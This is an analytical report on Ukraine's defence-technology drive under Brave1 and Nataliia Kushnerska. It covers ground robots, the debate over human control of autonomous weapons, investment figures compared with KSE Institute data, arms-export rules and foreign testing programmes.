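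Robots have also taken over some combat missions. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) compares two raids on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea. Ukraine sent commandos in August 2024 and a ground robot, carried by an uncrewed boat, in July 2026.

Little of this involves much autonomy. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered every machine remotely. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), an April commentary, says that most ground robots are still operated remotely. Any autonomy they have is usually for a specific task, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator.

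Driving on a battlefield is hard to automate because there are no lane markings and many obstacles that a person could climb over. The computing can be done on board, which makes the robot more expensive, or remotely, which makes it depend on a radio link again. CSIS reported in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground.

This weakens Kushnerska's manpower argument. RAND points out that remotely operated robots do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, because each robot still has an operator. But the operator survives when the enemy destroys the robot, which matters a great deal to an army that struggles to replace its losses. Ground robots have therefore helped Ukraine lose fewer soldiers, but they can't yet make up for its shortage of troops.

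### Who decides to kill

Kushnerska seems to have said very little in public about how far machines should decide whom to kill. No extended statement by her on human control, mistaken targets or the law of war has been found in English or Ukrainian, though some Ukrainian interviews may be hard to find. Her former superior and others involved in the programme have said more on the subject.

Fedorov was the most enthusiastic. Two months before his dismissal, he told Kramer (2026), in *Enter the killer robots*, "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons." He argued that such weapons would protect the countries that had them, and he expected robots eventually to do all the fighting. He said of the danger of AI in lethal weapons that "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides explained that the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. Kramer described AI in Ukrainian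 weapons as still at an early stage. Some commanders thought Fedorov's talk of a rapid move to unmanned warfare had little to do with conditions in the trenches.

Tsvok, whose centre belonged to the same ministry, was more cautious. He told LB.ua that the centre followed a "human-in-the-loop" model, in which AI makes recommendations and a person takes the final decision. But he said an automatic gun turret could operate by itself if the enemy could come from only one direction and there were certainly no friendly troops in the area. Where civilians might be present, he said, the risks would need managing. Frontliner describes a stricter usual practice, in which the turret's software flags possible targets and a person decides whether to fire.

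According to Bondar, Ukraine keeps people involved because, in at least one case, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody was killed, but the military concluded that it could not leave such decisions to a machine. She called this a matter of safety more than ethics, and said that Ukraine had no rules limiting military AI.

If that is the main reason, human control may not last, because the case for it weakens as the software gets better at telling soldiers apart. Better recognition would not fully answer other objections. An official in another Small Wars Journal article opposes letting ground robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live in the areas where Ukrainian forces fight. It is also much easier to tell a tank from a lorry than to judge whether a person is a civilian, or a soldier trying to surrender, as the Russians did in April.

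New Scientist reported in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024. According to *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article that examines the claim, a group of ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the decision to attack.

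The evidence for this is thin. The only source so far is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer who could benefit from a reputation for advanced technology, and Kyiv has not confirmed his claim. It could also be hard to check, because weapons that work without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. The test could have happened even if CSIS was right that autonomous warfare had not arrived, since CSIS could easily have missed a single secret trial in its interviews.

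Small Wars Journal also states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. That is hard to reconcile with the dozens of units that use terminal guidance, or with Bondar's statement that Ukraine has no such rules. The journal's legal argument is stronger. The law of war requires someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. When software makes the choice, it is harder to say whether the commander, the manufacturer or the state is responsible.

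Tsvok uses "human in the loop" to mean that a person approves each strike, while CSIS also uses it for operators who can override a system that would otherwise carry on. Both need a working link to the drone, and the loss of that link was one of Kushnerska's main reasons for wanting autonomy. Without a link, a person can keep control only by choosing the target beforehand, as with terminal guidance. A drone that keeps searching after it loses contact has to select a target itself or return without attacking.

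Kushnerska has not said which she would prefer. According to dev.ua, when she joined Roboneers in August 2025 she wrote that she hoped to help "make autonomy the standard on the battlefield" and stressed the need to produce more ground robots. By "autonomy" she may have meant only that the systems are uncrewed, because the Ukrainian military often uses "autonomous" for any uncrewed system, including one that a soldier steers. But Roboneers also makes gun turrets, which Tsvok gave as his example of a weapon that might safely fire without a person's approval. She does not seem to have said publicly since then which decisions she thinks a soldier should keep.

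## Bringing in foreign investors, testers and governments

Ukraine's arms makers could produce far more than the state could afford, so Kushnerska also looked for money and customers abroad. She offered investors an early stake in companies whose products soldiers were already using. Foreign manufacturers could learn from those soldiers whether their own equipment worked, and governments could see how to develop weapons quickly and cheaply.

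Kushnerska told Howe (2025), in *Ukraine’s Brave1 highlights progress, invites collaboration*, that Brave1 would work with any foreign company, fund or government body that wanted to develop Ukrainian defence technology. By then it had partnerships with manufacturers' associations in eleven countries, including Norway, Britain and the United States.

### How much private money came in

Kushnerska told Ukrinform in April 2025 that few foreign companies had taken the idea of investing in Ukrainian weapons seriously in 2023. By 2025 she counted more than 290 investors from 35 countries. Most were angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies.

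The first investments were about $20,000 to $30,000 each. By early 2025 a typical first round was $300,000 to $500,000. Publicly known deals reached $3 million to $5 million, and some undisclosed ones exceeded $10 million. More than 70 companies raised money in 2024, so if her total for the year is right, they raised at most about $570,000 each on average.

The 2024 total was $40 million, up from $8 million in 2023, and Kushnerska forecast $100 million for 2025. She conceded in Militarnyi's *Nataliia Kushnerska*, a report from a Kyiv forum in February 2025, that $40 million "may not be a big amount". Her article for the Kyiv Independent called the 2024 rise "eightfold", but it was fivefold by her own figures. An eightfold rise would mean a 2023 total of $5 million, so the article may have used an earlier estimate.

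KSE Institute later estimated that Ukrainian defence companies attracted about $129 million in 2025. Her forecast seems to have come true only if grants are counted. They made up more than half of the money, and many came from Brave1 itself. Equity, the money investors pay for a share of a company, came to $51 million.

| Year | Kushnerska: private investment ($m) | KSE Institute: equity ($m) | KSE Institute: grants ($m) |
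|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 40 | 18 | 41 |
| 2025 | 100 (forecast) | 51 | 78 |

The two sources do not count the same deals. For 2024, KSE Institute's equity total is less than half of Kushnerska's figure for private investment, perhaps because she knew of deals that companies had kept secret. KSE Institute says undisclosed deals probably make the true total higher. By its count, investment in 2025 was about half what she forecast, but equity grew 2.8-fold in a year, slightly faster than the 2.5-fold growth she expected. She was probably right about the trend, but the $100 million remains unconfirmed.

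The largest deals went to AI and other software. According to KSE Institute, investors see software as less risky than hardware and less exposed to export bans, and many are reluctant to finance arms production. Swarmer, the drone-swarm company, raised $15 million in 2025, nearly 30 percent of the year's equity. It had earlier received two Brave1 grants totaling $250,000, and in February 2026 it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Kushnerska had hoped for this sequence, in which a grant pays for the prototype and investors then pay for growth. Ground robots, her first priority, attracted smaller sums. Tencore, one of the better-known makers, raised $3.74 million.

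Daria Yaniieva, who chairs the board of the Ukrainian accelerator and fund Defence Builder, warns in the KSE Institute report that success in battle shows a product is relevant but doesn't prove the company can grow. Investors may also have to decide without seeing some technical details or deployment data, and many start-ups lack proper accounts.

Foreign governments have provided far more than private investors. KSE Institute puts their funding for Ukraine's defence industry at $6.1 billion in 2025, ten times the 2024 figure and about 120 times the equity investment that year. Under what Ukrainians call the Danish model, a foreign government pays a Ukrainian company for weapons that go to Ukraine's forces. One maker of long-range drones tripled its workforce after winning a large contract in 2024, mainly thanks to a partner state's money.

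### The export ban

The Danish model did not let companies sell to foreign armies, and investors wanted to know whether that would ever be allowed. Kushnerska told Ukrinform that the end of the wartime export ban was only a matter of time. President Zelenskyy was less encouraging that spring, saying exports would give Ukraine an economic advantage "after the war", according to Mezha's *Companies want to open arms exports, the state is against it*.

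He changed course within months and announced controlled exports in September 2025. In February 2026 the state commission that licenses arms sales approved most of 40 applications. Davyd Aloian, a senior security official, predicted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine's 2026 defence exports could hit 'several billion dollars', official says* (2026) that sales could reach several billion dollars that year. Until then, according to Lawfare, Ukraine had exported almost nothing, and most of what it did export was components for weapons it had delivered earlier.

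The first military exporter officials named was selling know-how. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Identifies 1st Military Exporter, Approves Linza 3.0 Drone for Production* describes permission to make a Ukrainian drone in Germany, at a joint venture between Frontline Robotics and the German company Quantum Systems. The factory mainly supplies Ukrainian troops.

Exports of finished weapons followed in July, when the Ukrainian company F-Drones sent a batch of its F10 strike drones to the US military, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine clears its first-ever export of finished combat drones*. The company had come sixth among 25 suppliers in a Pentagon trial and won an order for 2,000 drones. In October Japan's defence ministry signed a contract for interceptors from SkyFall, according to Militarnyi's *Japan Ordered Ukrainian Interceptor Drones From SkyFall* (2026). The following month two Ukrainian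 companies won NATO tenders for the first time, according to Safronov's *Two Ukrainian Companies Win NATO Tenders for the First Time* (2026).

F-Drones got its permit through the existing procedure. On 1 July the government also adopted a faster one, described in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Simplified export procedure*. A company applies to the export control service with evidence of a buyer, such as a draft contract. Within three days the service sends copies to the defence ministry and the security and intelligence agencies. They have until about day 20 to object, and if they don't reply, they are treated as having approved. The service decides by day 30. The buyer's country must have joined Ukraine's "Drone Deal" scheme, the product must not be on a list of critical goods, and the order must be worth at least UAH 15 million (about $335,000) unless it is for components.

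Three months later the fast track had not produced any permits, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026). Laichter's *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper* (2026) found that the government had still not finished the lists of eligible countries and critical goods. Companies therefore did not know what they could sell or to whom, although, according to Janes, Zelenskyy had said in June that at least 27 countries were taking part.

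Exporters must also pay the state 20 percent of the value of finished products and 30 percent of the value of components. Anastasiia Mishkina, who runs the industry association Tech Force in UA, gave Laichter the example of a Ukrainian sensor that costs $120 to make and competes with a Chinese one priced at $150. If the Ukrainian company matches that price, it pays the state $45 and keeps $105, which is $15 less than the sensor cost to make.

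Fedirko, of the arms makers' association, adds in LB.ua's *Five flaws in Ukraine’s arms export decree* (2026) that a company must pay before it gets a decision, with no clear way to get a refund if refused. The minimum order also excludes the small trial batches that foreign armies usually buy first. By his count, private companies had signed no more than ten small export contracts by late August 2026, which makes Aloian's figure of several billion dollars look very unlikely.

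Kushnerska's prediction has only partly come true so far. Ukraine now allows some weapons exports case by case, but few companies have benefited. The prediction was fairly safe because she gave no date, though she made it while the president was postponing exports until after the war.

In October 2025, 51 percent of drone makers were considering moving production abroad, according to *Exports under special supervision* (2026), an analysis by the Polish state-funded think tank OSW. Their main reasons were security, cited by 89 percent of those companies, and export restrictions, cited by 61 percent. Zelenskyy has criticised companies that make interceptors abroad "behind the state's back" and warned that they could lose state contracts.

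He prefers joint ventures that Kyiv has approved. In June 2026, the German ground-robot maker ARX Robotics formed a joint venture with Roboneers, the company Kushnerska had joined the year before. ARX had exhibited at the February 2025 forum where she spoke, but the two companies may well have met some other way. Two months after the deal, Fedirko said that only one Ukrainian manufacturer's joint venture abroad was operating. He was probably referring to Frontline's, so ARX and Roboneers may still have been preparing to start.

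### Testing foreign weapons at the front

Foreign companies can also try out their products in Ukraine through Test in Ukraine, which Brave1 announced in July 2025, the month after Kushnerska left. A company applies to Brave1 and sends its product, and soldiers at the front try it and report back quickly on how well it works. By mid-August, 45 companies had applied, according to DSEI's *'Test in Ukraine' initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025). Kohanets's *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* reports that Hrytseniuk, Kushnerska's successor, said companies would not have to wait months for testing permits. There seems to be no public count of completed trials, so it is hard to tell how much the programme has achieved.

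Airbus (2026) announced on 1 July that its defence division would bring technologies into Test in Ukraine and set up joint task forces with Brave1. It called the agreement Brave1's first strategic industrial partnership with a Western company. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, so it is better evidence of interest than of results.

Feedback may be more useful to a company that follows the trial closely. Roman Knyazhenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Skyeton, told a conference covered by Resilience Media that any feedback from the front reflects a certain perspective. Skyeton therefore sends its own experts to watch its drones in use, and even its finance chief talks to soldiers. A foreign company that only reads a report will learn less. It could instead set up a research centre in Ukraine with a local partner. Kushnerska said that some countries were willing to help pay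 for such cooperation and that Brave1 was working to arrange it.

A company's own government can also slow it down. Airlogix, a Ukrainian company with a joint venture in the United States, normally changes its products within weeks. It told Defense One (2026) that getting a US licence to send technology developed in the United States to Ukraine can take four months, even when the design draws on information from the Ukrainian front.

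The European Union and Ukraine also announced BraveTech EU in July 2025 to connect Brave1 with the EU's support for defence innovation. Its results are hard to judge so far. EU-funded grants made up little more than 1 percent of the money Brave1 had awarded by September 2026, and it is unclear whether they came from this programme.

### What other countries can copy

Kushnerska told Ukrinform that many countries were reviewing their weapons with Ukraine as a model. She said they had realised that cheaper and more efficient equipment could now do some kinds of fighting. But she seems to have given Western buyers little specific advice. At the Kyiv International Economic Forum, she praised Ukrainian developers for their speed and low costs, then asked other countries for money, technology and advice, according to Odessa Journal's *The Ukrainian defense innovation industry*. Her most useful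 idea for Western buyers may be the flexible contract she proposed for Ukraine.

A Norwegian officer who nominated Kushnerska for an award in 2025 credited her with influence in Europe, but people write nominations to praise the candidate. Martin Jõesaar, of the EU's defence innovation office, said in EEAS's *Defence Tech Innovations Forum* that Europeans had "a lot to learn" from Ukraine, while thanking Brave1 for its conferences. Neither tribute mentions a purchasing rule that a European government changed.

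The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, a roughly $1 billion plan to buy more than 200,000 cheap attack drones by 2027, is a more practical test. F-Drones won its order under this programme. Suppliers compete in trials and the best get orders, then a new group competes for a larger round. This resembles Ukraine's approach, although the Pentagon may have arrived at it independently.

Laichter found that the Pentagon had set a price of $4,500 per drone, while a Ukrainian unit had contracted to pay about $513 for drones with similar key specifications. US rules against Chinese components probably explain some of the price difference, and Ukraine also limits what its drone makers can earn. A country that adopts competitive trials can therefore still pay far more than Ukraine does.

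Robert Tollast, a research fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, partly credits Brave1's online marketplace for Ukraine's progress, because units there buy "what they know works well". He also says that the units' "will for survival and lethality drives efficiency". A peacetime army could copy the marketplace by giving its brigades a budget and a catalogue, but they would know much less about what works, and a bad choice would seldom get anyone killed. Yaniieva likewise considers live battlefield learning the core advantage of Ukrainian companies, and says it changes fast. A copy of today's best Ukrainian drone might therefore soon be outdated.

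Peacetime governments also have less reason to tolerate failure. Ukraine's auditors criticised Brave1's grant-making even during a war for survival, and auditors elsewhere would probably object sooner. Letting every brigade choose its own equipment is harder to justify for an army that expects to maintain it for decades. Small grants are easier to justify because a failed $5,000 project costs little. Any defence ministry could also invite soldiers to judge prototypes.

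Britain is trying to learn from the war by taking part in Ukraine's supply effort. James Gavin of the British defence ministry's procurement arm said at DSEI that Taskforce Hirst, which mainly supports repair and maintenance, encourages small British companies to work with Ukraine, find out what its forces need and improve their equipment. Those companies get some of the combat feedback that the British army cannot give them, though presumably only while the war lasts.
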